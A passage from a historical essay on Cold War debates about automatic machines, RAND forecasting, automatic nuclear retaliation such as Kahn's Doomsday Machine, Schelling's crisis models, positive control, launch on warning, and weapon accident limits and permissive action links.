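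He discussed automatic machines alongside nuclear energy and weather control. He traced automatic control back to the speed governor on James Watt's steam engine and expected electronics to take it much further. He did not discuss a machine that pursues the wrong goal or one that designs its successor. Weather control alarmed him more than automation, since a country that changed its own climate would change its neighbors' too.

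Von Neumann's general conclusion still applies to machines. He thought banning dangerous research would fail because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and he wrote that "for progress there is no cure." He saw no automatic route to safety and recommended patience, flexibility and day-to-day judgment. That advice is reasonable when people have days to decide, but it is less useful when they have only minutes.

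### Enthusiasts and a skeptic

Paul Armer, who ran RAND's computer department, wrote "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" in 1960 to improve the climate for research on artificial intelligence. He thought people wasted effort arguing about whether machines can really think. He believed that intelligence has many dimensions, and that a machine can be ahead of people on one and far behind on another. Armer was defending the field against ridicule, so he concentrated on whether machines could be intelligent rather than on who would control them.

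Howard Campaigne, a senior mathematician at the National Security Agency, was even keener on thinking machines. In *Time Is*, a paper he read at a conference that September, Campaigne (1964) said that if anyone can build a thinking machine, "then it must be done; it is a matter of self-respect." He compared it to climbing Everest and putting a man on the moon. He did not claim that the agency needed such a machine for its work. The paper is marked unclassified, so it doesn't reveal a secret program.

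Campaigne reviewed five abilities that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky thought any thinking machine would need: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. To show how much searching planning can save, he imagined a problem with six unknowns, each with 40 possible values. A blind search has to cover 40⁶ combinations, or about 4 billion. If the machine can find an intermediate goal that settles three unknowns first, it has to cover only 2 × 40³, or 128,000. Researchers had demonstrated all of these abilities except induction, by which he meant jumping to general conclusions from a few cases.

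Campaigne worried that people and the machine might fail to understand each other, but only because the machine would then be useless. He wrote nothing about keeping it under control. He repeated Good's idea that a machine with no limit on its learning would be the last invention anyone had to make, but left out Good's condition that the machine be docile. Campaigne's bibliography, which JF Ptak Science Books reprints, includes Armer's paper and a May 1963 text by Good on the "Ultra-Intelligent Machine." Good's idea had therefore reached the National Security Agency before Good published the finished paper.

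RAND also employed a skeptic, the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, as a consultant in 1964, and it issued his paper "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" in December 1965. The paper argued that the field repeatedly had quick success on simple problems and then stagnated. Dreyfus compared the optimists to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress toward the moon. He argued that a good chess player notices which part of the board matters instead of counting out thousands of moves, and that a listener uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous sentence means. He thought a digital computer could do neither because it handles information in separate, explicit steps.

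Dreyfus was right that the methods of 1965 would stall, but wrong about what digital computers could eventually do. Programs now play chess better than any person and cope with ambiguous sentences. The language programs mostly learned from enormous numbers of examples, not from hand-written rules. A planner who believed Dreyfus in 1965 had no reason to prepare for Good's machine, but should still have worried about officers who trusted a computer to understand a situation.

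### Eighty-two people and four questionnaires

RAND's largest attempt to predict when these developments would occur was a survey that ran from June 1963 to January 1964. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organizers then send back a summary of everyone's answers, ask people with unusual opinions for their reasons, and let everyone revise. This is meant to keep famous experts or persuasive talkers from swaying the group.

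Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, including 35 RAND staff and 7 RAND consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention, and weapons, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. For most events, respondents estimated the year by which the event had a 50 percent chance of happening.

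These are some of the automation panel's final answers. Half of the answers fell between the two dates in the last column.

| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft and predicts their paths | 1974 | 1970–1977 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making by management in industry and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
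| A direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| International agreements that use wealth from automation to guarantee everyone a minimum | 2024 | 2018–2100 |

Before using the IQ item, Gordon and Helmer asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The answers varied widely, and at least a quarter were "never". The science panel, which had a nearly identical item, agreed that this would not happen for decades, if ever. For the automation panel, Gordon and Helmer replaced the question with the one about IQ tests. The median answer was then 1995, with the middle half of answers between 1985 and 2025. In the last round, the median moved to 1990 and the spread became much narrower.

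Gordon and Helmer presented this as a successful removal of ambiguity. The question became easier to answer, but it lost the part that mattered for control. People can still decide everything a machine is used for when it scores 150 on a test, but it is much less obvious who decides if machines become the most significant intelligence on earth. One respondent had suggested treating computers as "colleagues" rather than as servants or slaves, which Gordon and Helmer listed among the study's surprises.

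The panel worried mainly about jobs. Almost everyone thought automation would cause serious unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval, but most thought suitable measures, such as retraining and new kinds of work, would prevent the worst. Gordon and Helmer noted that automatic decision-making might help direct strategic and tactical combat, but they did not ask the panel who would be able to overrule it.

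### The panel on preventing war

The war-prevention panel came closer to the question of control. Its median estimate was a 10 percent chance of another major war within ten years and a 20 percent chance within 25, which Gordon and Helmer called "clearly intolerable". If such a war came, the panel on average gave an 11 percent chance that it would start inadvertently and only a 7 percent chance that it would start with a surprise attack out of the blue. It attributed most of the remaining risk to the escalation of a political crisis or a small war.

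Multiplying the figures gives the chance of an inadvertent major war within ten years:

0.10 × 0.11 = 0.011, or about 1 in 90.

This figure is rough because it combines a median with an average from fewer than 20 people. Like Wiener's war machine, they had no record of nuclear wars to learn from.

Respondents proposed 42 ways to make war less likely. Greater security for command and control and for retaliatory forces came near the top. So did equipping both sides with weapons that could survive an attack and respond after a delay but were useless for a surprise attack. The delay would give people time to find out what had happened, which directly addresses Wiener's time-scale problem. Encouraging scientists to refuse to improve weapons came near the bottom.

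### What the dates were worth

A Delphi survey shows what a group of people believed at a particular time and how far they agreed. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that many questions were vague and that experts in one subject answered questions about another. The panels also kept changing. The automation panel returned 10 questionnaires in the first round and 19 in the last, and only 15 percent of its participants answered all four rounds. Its answers moved closer together partly because different people were answering.

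Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because people can agree on a wrong date. Like other RAND papers, the survey is no evidence that the Air Force based its plans on having a brilliant machine in 1990.

A median date marks only an even chance, so a forecast can still be sound if the date passes without the event. Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels when they would be 90 percent sure, and that date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median. The median date for the IQ machine, 1990, was 26 years away, so the same ratio puts the 90 percent date about 47 years away, in 2011. General-purpose programs that could read IQ test questions in English and answer them well arrived in the 2020s, so the panel was too optimistic even when judged by the later date.

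Several other forecasts were wrong too. Air traffic controllers still do not track every small aircraft, and countries have not agreed to share the wealth from automation. Outside automation, the median predicted date for controlled fusion power was 1986, and Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 1984 included a permanent base on the moon. They put the population in 2000 at about 5.1 billion, which was about a billion too low. The forecast about management decisions is hard to score because "widespread" is so vague.

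RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) gives a more favorable view of the survey, noting that many of its predictions came true, including artificial organs. The mixed record is fairly normal. A report for Open Philanthropy describes earlier analyses, which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. Herman Kahn, who had worked at RAND, and Anthony Wiener later listed 100 innovations they thought likely by 2000 and expected at least 90 of them to come true. Coefficient Giving counts about 45 that did.

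## Strategists' arguments for and against automatic retaliation

RAND's panel on preventing war had thought highly of weapons that could survive an attack and respond after a delay. Other strategists examined the opposite idea, automatic retaliation, in which an attack triggers the response without a new human decision.

The main argument for automatic retaliation was that it would make the threat to retaliate credible. Suppose Soviet bombs destroy American air bases but spare the cities, and Moscow warns that the cities are next if the United States hits back. Retaliating would save nobody and would get millions more Americans killed. A president might well hold back, and a Soviet planner who expects this has less to fear from attacking. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked at RAND, set out the general problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Carrying out such a threat hurts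 both sides, and a government that says it may retaliate admits that it may not. It can remove the doubt by giving up the choice, for instance to a machine that nobody can switch off.

A machine that needs no order could also retaliate after an attack had killed the president or cut the lines to the bases. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), RAND's Albert Wohlstetter listed six obstacles for any retaliatory force. The force has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive a decision, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses and destroy its targets. If the force depends on an order, an enemy can stop it at the third obstacle, however many bombers survive.

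Both arguments assume that the enemy knows about the machine and believes it will work. A secret one would deter nobody.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in a passage of *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that Air Force Magazine abridged as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a $10 billion device whose only function is to kill everyone on earth. Its owners bury it, perhaps thousands of feet down, and connect it to a computer that receives reports from hundreds of sensors around the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device.

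Kahn called the Doomsday Machine hypothetical and almost a caricature, but he thought it would clarify what strategists were really proposing. Apart from possible coding errors, it looked like the ideal way to deter a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would automatically kill himself and his whole population.

A summary of Kahn's book by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he later founded, lists six properties he wanted in a deterrent. The Doomsday Machine does well on most of them.

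| Property | The Doomsday Machine |
|---|---|
| Frightening | An attack kills everyone, including the attacker. |
| Inexorable | The computer needs no decision, so the enemy cannot scare or bargain its owners out of retaliating. |
| Persuasive | The rule is simple enough for any enemy to understand. |
| Cheap | It costs about a fifth of one year's American military spending. |
| Not accident-prone | Kahn thought it did well, coding errors aside. |
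| Controllable | It fails completely. |

According to Time's *Fy for Doomsday*, the physicist W. H. Clark argued that near-Doomsday bombs were already possible, and were cheap and simple enough for smaller countries to build.

The rating for accidents is the least well supported. QuoteWise's *Herman Kahn* includes a clause that the magazine left out, in which Kahn credited the machine with minimizing accidents and miscalculations. But nobody could test the complete machine, and a test might reveal faults such as coding errors. The computer also could not tell a Soviet attack from five explosions with another cause.

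Kahn rejected the machine mainly because nobody could control it. Even if it gave deterrence the best possible chance of working, he wrote, one still had to ask what happened if deterrence failed. In that case the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically."

As a hypothetical example, suppose an ordinary deterrent has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, and that the resulting war kills 300 million people. The average toll is 3 million a year. If the Doomsday Machine reduces the chance of failure to 1 in 1,000 but a failure kills all 3 billion people then alive, the average is still 3 million a year, and nobody is left to recover. The machine would have to fail less than one-tenth as often as the ordinary deterrent to lower the average toll.

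Kahn would also have objected if a person, rather than a machine, triggered the retaliation. He doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the entire world. For him, control also required options between doing nothing and killing everyone.

He then extended the idea to lesser offenses. In his Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, the computer follows world affairs, and the United States publishes a criminal code for the Soviet Union that makes the end of the world the penalty for any violation. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to have a machine, so nobody could comply with both.

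Kahn had been afraid that some colonel would draw up a formal requirement for a Doomsday Machine, but hardly anyone he spoke to defended the idea. He was more worried about what he called the Homicide Pact Machine, which makes any failure of deterrence lead automatically to the destruction of both countries. He thought it had many of the Doomsday Machine's faults in a milder form, and that it was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

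Daniel Ellsberg, who also worked at RAND, recalls that Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither superpower had built a Doomsday Machine or ever would. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for sending launch orders if the country's leaders were dead, although it used ordinary missiles.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling imagined coercing the Soviets with a little black box that would probably not start a war. The box contains a roulette wheel that spins once a day, each time with a small and known chance of starting a total war. The owner shows the Soviets that the box will run until they meet his demands and that he cannot turn it off.

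The chance has to be small because the danger starts at once. With an ordinary deterrent, nothing happens unless the enemy attacks, so an oversized threat does no harm. The box endangers its owner from the first day. If the risk is 1 percent a week, the chance of war after n weeks is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 4 percent after four weeks and 41 percent after a year. The Soviets can end the risk by giving in, and the sooner they do, the safer everyone is.

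Schelling added in a footnote that a more automatic box may be less risky. If the owner could stop it, the Soviets might hold out, hoping he would lose his nerve, while the wheel kept spinning. This argument for automation is better than the one based on Kahn's machine, but it works only if one side has a box, because two boxes with contradictory demands would run until one went off.

In Schelling's view, a crisis already works like the box, so nobody needed to build it. Forces go on alert, information is incomplete, and decisions depend on who happens to be in the room. A government that sends troops into a disputed area creates some risk of a war it never chose, and its opponent knows this. Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope on which a person may slip, not a cliff edge from which he decides whether to jump.

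He warned that coming through one crisis safely proves little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. This also makes his theory hard to check, because a peaceful outcome is consistent with a risk of either 1 in 5 or 1 in 1,000, and nobody can repeat the crisis to find out which was right.

### How two alert systems raise each other's alarm

In his RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book, Schelling asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. He used the example of an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

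In his first model they mostly could not. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and attacking at the same moment 0. Let P be the chance that the other side attacks when it has no good reason to, perhaps by mistake. Then

value of waiting = (1 − P) × 1 + P × (−0.5)

value of attacking = (1 − P) × 0.5 + P × 0.

If P is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so a sensible government waits. If P is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so it attacks. The two choices are worth the same when P is 0.5. When both sides are below 0.5 and know it, each can see that the other will wait, so worrying about the other's worries gives neither a reason to attack. If either side goes above 0.5, both attack at once, so fear does not have a gradual effect.

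Schelling got the gradual effect by adding warning systems that make mistakes. A system can take a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. With the same equipment, officers who demand less evidence before responding will miss fewer real attacks but act on more false alarms. The two sides can then drive each other's risk upward:

1. Side A decides that a surprise attack has become more likely.
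2. Its officers start to accept weaker evidence, which makes A more likely to attack because of a false alarm.
3. Side B notices that A has become more dangerous, and its officers accept weaker evidence too.
4. A now has more to fear from B than it did at the start, and its officers lower their standard again.

Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each begins with a 1 percent yearly chance of attacking by mistake, then repeatedly adds half of the other's current chance to its original 1 percent (again, the numbers are invented). Each side's chance rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 percent, and approaches 2. If each adds nine tenths of the other's chance, it approaches 10 percent. If each adds all of it, the chance keeps climbing. Schelling's general condition for stability is that the product of the two rates of reaction is less than 1.

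Each government acts reasonably at every step, yet both end up in more danger. Schelling showed that two equally trustworthy sides might be better off without warning systems, provided they still valued peace more than a successful surprise attack. But an agreement to react less readily to warnings would be hard to enforce, because neither side can observe how much evidence the other will demand in an emergency. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

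The model shows how a spiral could happen but not how likely one was. Nobody knew the rates of reaction, and a government that measured its own in peacetime could not assume its officers would react the same way in a crisis.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling wrote that accidents do not cause wars but can trigger decisions that do, and that the pressure to strike quickly makes those decisions worse. If a country's weapons can survive an attack, its leaders can wait for better evidence, and the enemy, knowing this, can be calmer. He pointed out that keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more accidents and still make an accidental war less likely.

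### Positive control of bombers

The Air Force wanted its bombers off the ground before an attack arrived. RAND had warned in an earlier study that Soviet bombers and missiles could destroy the planned American strike force. In a memorandum to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Launching of the Strategic Air Command Alert Force*, the Air Force chief of staff complained of poor early warning, slow decisions and a lack of authority to launch. He ordered Strategic Air Command to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defense emergency, effective March 1, 1958. The bombers would need a further order to go on to their targets.

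The Air Force first called positive control "Fail Safe". According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, bomber crews flew toward a preassigned point and had to turn around there unless they received a coded order to continue. If they received it, they had to check the order and get another confirmation. Normally only the president could give the final order, though other senior officials in Washington could do so if he was unable to act. Crews could not arm their weapons until they had passed the point, and their commanders could call them back even then.

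Historians often credit Wohlstetter with the idea, but in his 1958 paper he described the procedure as recently adopted. He explained that if bombers were instead sent off with instructions to attack unless recalled, one crew with a broken radio could start a war by itself during a false alarm.

Suppose there are 500 bombers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a radio message (Wohlstetter gave no such figures). If the crews attack unless recalled, the chance that at least one carries on after a false alarm is

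1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

If bombers attack unless recalled, the chance that at least one misses its recall because of a faulty radio is over 99 percent after ten false alarms. Under positive control, bombers with faulty radios return home. In a real war, an average of half a bomber out of 500 would turn back for this reason.

The planes took off automatically but still needed a decision before they could attack. In terms of Wiener's time-scale problem, the Air Force had delayed the point after which the attack could not be stopped.

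The chief of staff was too confident in claiming that this carried not "the slightest risk" if the alarm was false. Wohlstetter wrote that positive control did not eliminate accidents and could only somewhat reduce the chance that a government would misjudge its enemy. He also pointed out that an observer cannot tell a fail-safe flight's final destination. Soviet radar operators might therefore mistake a precaution that Americans knew they could reverse for an attack, which could set off Schelling's spiral.

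Positive control also did not solve the problem of how to retaliate if the president was killed. Bombers that receive no order return to base, so an enemy could prevent their attack by destroying Washington before the order was given. Letting more people give the order makes retaliation more certain but also makes an unauthorized attack easier. In the 1959 RAND study *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen suggested coded locks to limit that danger.

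### Missiles and launch on warning

A ballistic missile cannot turn back after launch. In the same Air Force memorandum, the chief of staff accepted that early warning radars would produce false targets, and wrote that "we most certainly would not want to launch our own missiles" in response to them. Engineers could in principle have added a radio-controlled self-destruct device to the missiles, but an enemy who learned the signal could have used it to stop a genuine retaliatory strike.

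The Air Force had two main ways to protect its land-based missiles. It could put them in strong underground silos and hope that enough survived, or it could fire them before the Soviet warheads arrived, a policy called launch on warning. This policy is not fully automatic because a president still makes the decision, but he has very little time.

Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that officials argued for decades about whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack. In 1959 the MIT professor Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors might give enough warning to fire the missiles in time. Soon afterward, a National Security Council study questioned whether the United States should ever launch "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone. One witness recalled that Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, furiously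 told a general that the country would never do so, even if it had to buy 10,000 missiles instead. In 1961, however, McNamara assured a senator that fifteen minutes was enough time to assess a warning, consult the president and launch many of the weapons.

That schedule was tight. RAND analysts estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. With fifteen minutes of warning from radar, only eight remained to check the alarm, find the president and get his decision. Satellites later raised the warning to nearly thirty minutes for missiles fired from the Soviet Union, but submarines could fire from much closer. A 1981 Pentagon study allowed 3.5 minutes between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and attacks on American command posts. The study found no combination of equipment and procedures that was fast enough.

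Many of the harshest critics were insiders. Paul Nitze, a veteran hawk, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, though he thought the country might be forced into it. Pentagon analysts wrote in 1978 that a president could decide in a few minutes but should not have to. The military nevertheless put a version of launch on warning, called launch under attack, into the war plan in October 1979. William Odom, an Army officer on the White House staff, objected that the warning system was not good enough and that the American missiles would mostly hit "empty Soviet silos". Their explosions could also destroy other American warheads arriving later.

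Supporters replied that the option did not have to work well, so long as Soviet planners could not rule it out. Harold Brown, who became defense secretary in 1977, argued in the early 1970s that the option would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive. At a 1975 meeting, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow guessing, and the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, saw no disadvantage in appearing irrational. This reasoning is close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. But Schelling had warned that keeping an enemy guessing about one's own intentions may look like a bluff, and that the uncertainty should come from events outside one's control.

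### Guesses about Soviet planners

All these arguments depended on what Soviet leaders believed, and American strategists had little evidence of that. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon (2009) faults Kahn and other writers on escalation for relying on rational choice, which might be rare after the first nuclear explosion. These writers were also badly mistaken in assuming that Soviet commanders would respect the same limits as Americans.

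In the New Left Review in 1962, two outside critics, Goldstein and Miller, said that nobody could quantify the chance of human error or mechanical failure starting a war. That was a fair objection to official assurances, but they also predicted that the chance would grow geometrically along with the arsenals, which they had no way of knowing either.

American and Soviet negotiators came close to discussing automatic retaliation directly in 1970. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the arms talks, asked whether governments should fire missiles solely on signals from a warning system that might be wrong. The senior Soviet officer, General Ogarkov, resented the question and told an American general that, as a military man, he should know the answer. Ogarkov later hinted that American manuals already assumed launch on warning. If he meant it, the Soviets were already taking the threat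 of an American launch on warning into account while Smith was trying to disown it. Without evidence that the Soviets would otherwise have attacked, it is impossible to say whether the threat ever stopped them.

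## Calculating the risk of accident and designing locks for weapons

Positive control kept bomber crews from attacking without an order, but it could not prevent a crash, a short circuit or tampering from setting off a bomb. Weapon designers had to meet what engineers call the always/never requirement, which is that a nuclear weapon must always work when properly ordered and never otherwise.

The two demands conflict, as Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, explains. Any part that prevents an accidental explosion can also fail in a real attack and turn the weapon into a dud. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety switch closes by mistake in 1 crash out of 1,000, and that it fails to close on a proper order 1 time in 1,000. With two switches in a row, both have to close by mistake, so the chance in a crash is

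0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Either switch can spoil a proper attack, so the chance of a dud rises to

1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.2 percent.

The second switch doubles the number of duds but makes an accident a thousand times less likely. This looks like a very good tradeoff if the switches fail independently, but a crash may damage both at once.

Until the mid-1950s, crews used a much simpler safeguard, keeping the nuclear core in a separate capsule and inserting it only when they expected to use the bomb. Stevens (2001), an engineer who spent three decades on weapon safety, writes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that the president could control the weapons by controlling the capsules. Designers then began to seal the core permanently inside the weapon. Sealed weapons needed less maintenance and could be ready within minutes, but they always contained everything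 needed for a nuclear explosion.

The change worried Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, who had once run Sandia. A board of officers under a Navy captain, William Klee, examined 14 sealed weapon projects over about six weeks in early 1957 and made 18 recommendations. Some people at Sandia complained of "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratory spent a year working through the board's findings.

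### Comparing bombs with floods and earthquakes

Nobody could prove that a weapon would never go off by accident, so the armed services looked for a probability they could accept. An Army office at Fort Bliss, Texas, proposed one in a June 1955 study called "Acceptable Military Risks from Accidental Detonation of Atomic Weapons". According to the Federation of American Scientists, no copy seems to be publicly available, but the study's method and figures survive in the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957). Later writers often call this the Sandia report because the project, a joint military organization separate from the Sandia laboratory, had its field headquarters at Sandia Base in Albuquerque. The report carries a notice that publication does not mean the commander approved its conclusions.

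The Army analysts listed the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years and gave each an equivalent yield, the size of nuclear explosion that would have killed as many people or destroyed as much property. They then plotted how often disasters of each size had occurred. They reasoned that since the country had survived these disasters, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. They proposed accepting accidents at roughly the actual disaster rate in wartime and about a tenth of that rate in peacetime.

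The peacetime limits are below. The last column converts each one into the chance of at least one accident in ten years.

| Yield of the weapon | Tolerable accidents per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 percent |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 percent |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 3 in 10,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 2 percent |
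| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 8 percent |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 39 percent |

Added together, these rates allow an accidental nuclear explosion about once every 17 years. Most of the risk comes from the smallest weapons.

In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, tried to work out where the limits came from. The radius of destruction grows roughly as the cube root of the yield, so the area grows roughly as the two-thirds power. A bomb ten times as powerful therefore destroys about 4.6 times the area, and an accident with it should be about 4.6 times as rare. Hellman found that the limits follow this rule fairly well.

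Hellman was less impressed by the limit for the biggest bombs. Natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year, and an accident with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year would have to kill 50 million people to match that average. He called this figure ridiculously high and suspected sloppy work. But the peacetime limits were set at a tenth of the disaster rate, which reduces the implied toll to about 5 million, a conceivable number for a very large bomb near a big city.

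The 1957 report converted the limits into a target for each weapon. If A is the tolerable number of accidents per year, L is the weapon's life in years and N is the number of weapons of that yield, the tolerable chance of an accident over one weapon's life is

P = A × L / N.

For example, with an invented stockpile of 2,000 weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons, each lasting ten years, P is 0.008 × 10 / 2,000, or 1 in 25,000. Censors removed the stockpile sizes that the report assumed.

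The report recommended a design goal of less than a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per weapon over its lifetime. If that made a weapon militarily unusable, designers could use looser limits. For ready weapons, including those loaded on aircraft or launchers, these were 1 in 50,000 for yields above 10 kilotons and 1 in 10,000 for smaller ones. The report calculated that its limit for ready weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons gave a 78 percent chance of no accident in ten years.

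Even this standard was stricter than the report's first attempt. Weaver writes that the study accepted a 100 percent chance per decade of an explosion among atomic bombs loaded on planes. That figure matches a preliminary table for the smallest weapons, but the report later rejected the table's figures as too dangerous.

### What the limits left out

The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project admitted that the comparison with natural disasters ignored public reaction. People treat a flood as tragic but unavoidable. After a nuclear accident, the Project predicted, they would blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists, and political pressure might curtail the weapons program. An enemy might attack during the confusion, or American officers might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. The Project did not make the limits any stricter because of these dangers. RAND's *The Aftermath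 of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* examined the politics separately and also considered the possibility that an enemy might set off a weapon and make it look like an American accident.

Human error was the weakest part of the calculation. Sandia could estimate how often components failed, but nobody had good figures for mistakes by the people who handled the weapons. The report assumed, based on what it called "educated guesses", that these mistakes would cause about ten times as many accidents as component failures. Specifications for new weapons set exact targets for component failures but excluded human error, since a designer could not control how crews behaved.

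The overall limit was supposed to cover sabotage, among other causes, but the report gave no figure for it. A disaster rate is little help in estimating one, because saboteurs look for weaknesses to exploit, while the frequency of floods does not depend on whether anyone has found a weakness in a dam.

### Iklé's case for a lock inside the warhead

Fred Iklé, a social scientist at RAND, studied the risks of accidental and unauthorized nuclear detonation in a memorandum of October 15, 1958. Wellerstein (2018), in a short guide of the same name, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, calls the memorandum a key document in the history of nuclear safety. Iklé treated the two risks separately. The difference matters because a safeguard against one may be useless against the other. For example, two switches may both survive a fire, but a technician who understands them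 can deliberately bypass both.

Iklé did not think that the clean record so far proved much. A very small chance for each weapon can become a large one for a whole stockpile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each weapon has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going off in a given year, that there are 10,000 weapons, and that they fail independently. The chance of at least one explosion in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 percent.

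Over ten years it is about 63 percent.

A few years without an accidental nuclear explosion cannot rule out a much higher risk. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 per weapon-year, ten times higher, there would still be a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 weapon-years without an explosion. The early record was even less informative than this suggests, because most of the crashes up to 1958 involved older weapons with removable cores, many of which could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

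Iklé recalled, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that sometimes only one person, perhaps an airman, had access to a weapon and could have set it off alone. His memorandum, as quoted by Stevens, proposed "some form of lock sealed inside the warhead". Stevens thinks this may be the first description of what became the permissive action link. Iklé also called for more use of sensors that keep a weapon from arming until it has moved as it would in a real attack. According to Stevens, the memorandum contributed to the formal program for checking the reliability of people in sensitive nuclear jobs.

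### Sensors and the Army's objection

Sandia was already working on such sensors. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group warned that a knowledgeable person with a little time and equipment could set off any warhead it had studied, and concluded that guards were the main protection. Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, thought the protection should be built into the warhead. He had Stevens, then a junior colleague, obtain an experimental switch that would close only under the acceleration of a missile in flight. A warhead in a storage building or on a truck would not undergo that acceleration, so it would be much harder to set off by tampering.

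The Army objected that the switches might stop a warhead from working. Sandia had first planned for them to respond to the warhead's deceleration as it fell back into the atmosphere, but an Army officer argued that this could interfere with other equipment at the critical moment. Sandia's engineers turned the switches around so that they responded to the launch instead. The Air Force accepted them, but the Army never agreed that they were necessary.

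Air Force officers also objected to the devices out of pride. Sandia staff called them "goofproofers", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2022), and the officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

A sensor may not distinguish a bomb dropped on purpose from one that falls from a disintegrating plane, because both may go through much the same motions. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs of 4 megatons each. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its normal arming sequence. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later found that the accident had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. A single switch in the safe position had prevented an explosion. Weaver notes that Jones had evidence that short circuits or human error had put similar switches in the wrong position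 during flights.

If each of four mechanisms had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and they failed independently, the chance of all four failing would be 1 in 100 million. At Goldsboro, one event defeated three of the four, which on these invented figures left a 1 in 100 chance that the last would fail too.

### Locks that need a code

A sensor is also useless against a crew that launches its missile on purpose, because it detects a normal launch. In Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), the weapons laboratories listed such a launch among the hazards that had grown as more weapons went on alert. They worried that a crew might act on bad local information or misread a nearby nuclear accident. They also worried about sabotage, mental illness, and an allied force seizing American weapons on its soil. The usual precaution was the two-man rule, which never leaves one person alone with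 a weapon but does little to stop a group acting together.

The laboratories recommended seriously considering coded switches for every weapon on ready alert and every weapon deployed with foreign forces. A permissive action link is a switch inside the weapon that blocks arming until somebody enters a code kept by higher authority. Without the code, a soldier who has the weapon, the training and a plausible reason to fire still cannot use it.

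A thief who can get at the switch may be able to bypass such a lock. The laboratories therefore wanted to combine it with a device that would disable the weapon if anyone broke in. They only needed the lock to delay a thief long enough for guards or troops to recover the weapon. They also suggested removing unnecessary details from the manuals, which Stevens thought taught soldiers too much about how the weapons worked.

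In June 1962, President Kennedy approved permissive links for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in National Security Action Memorandum 160. According to *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), the first purpose of the links was to stop allies from using the weapons without American consent. By August 1963 the White House was also considering a link for Minuteman, the new intercontinental missile kept in silos in the United States.

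The military's main objection was that a lock could stop a valid order. If one headquarters holds all the codes, an enemy can disable the weapons by destroying it or cutting its communications. If many officers hold them, a code is more likely to leak. The weapons laboratories shared part of this worry and warned in a 1961 report that a command system must not accidentally give an enemy a way to disable a large part of the American force.

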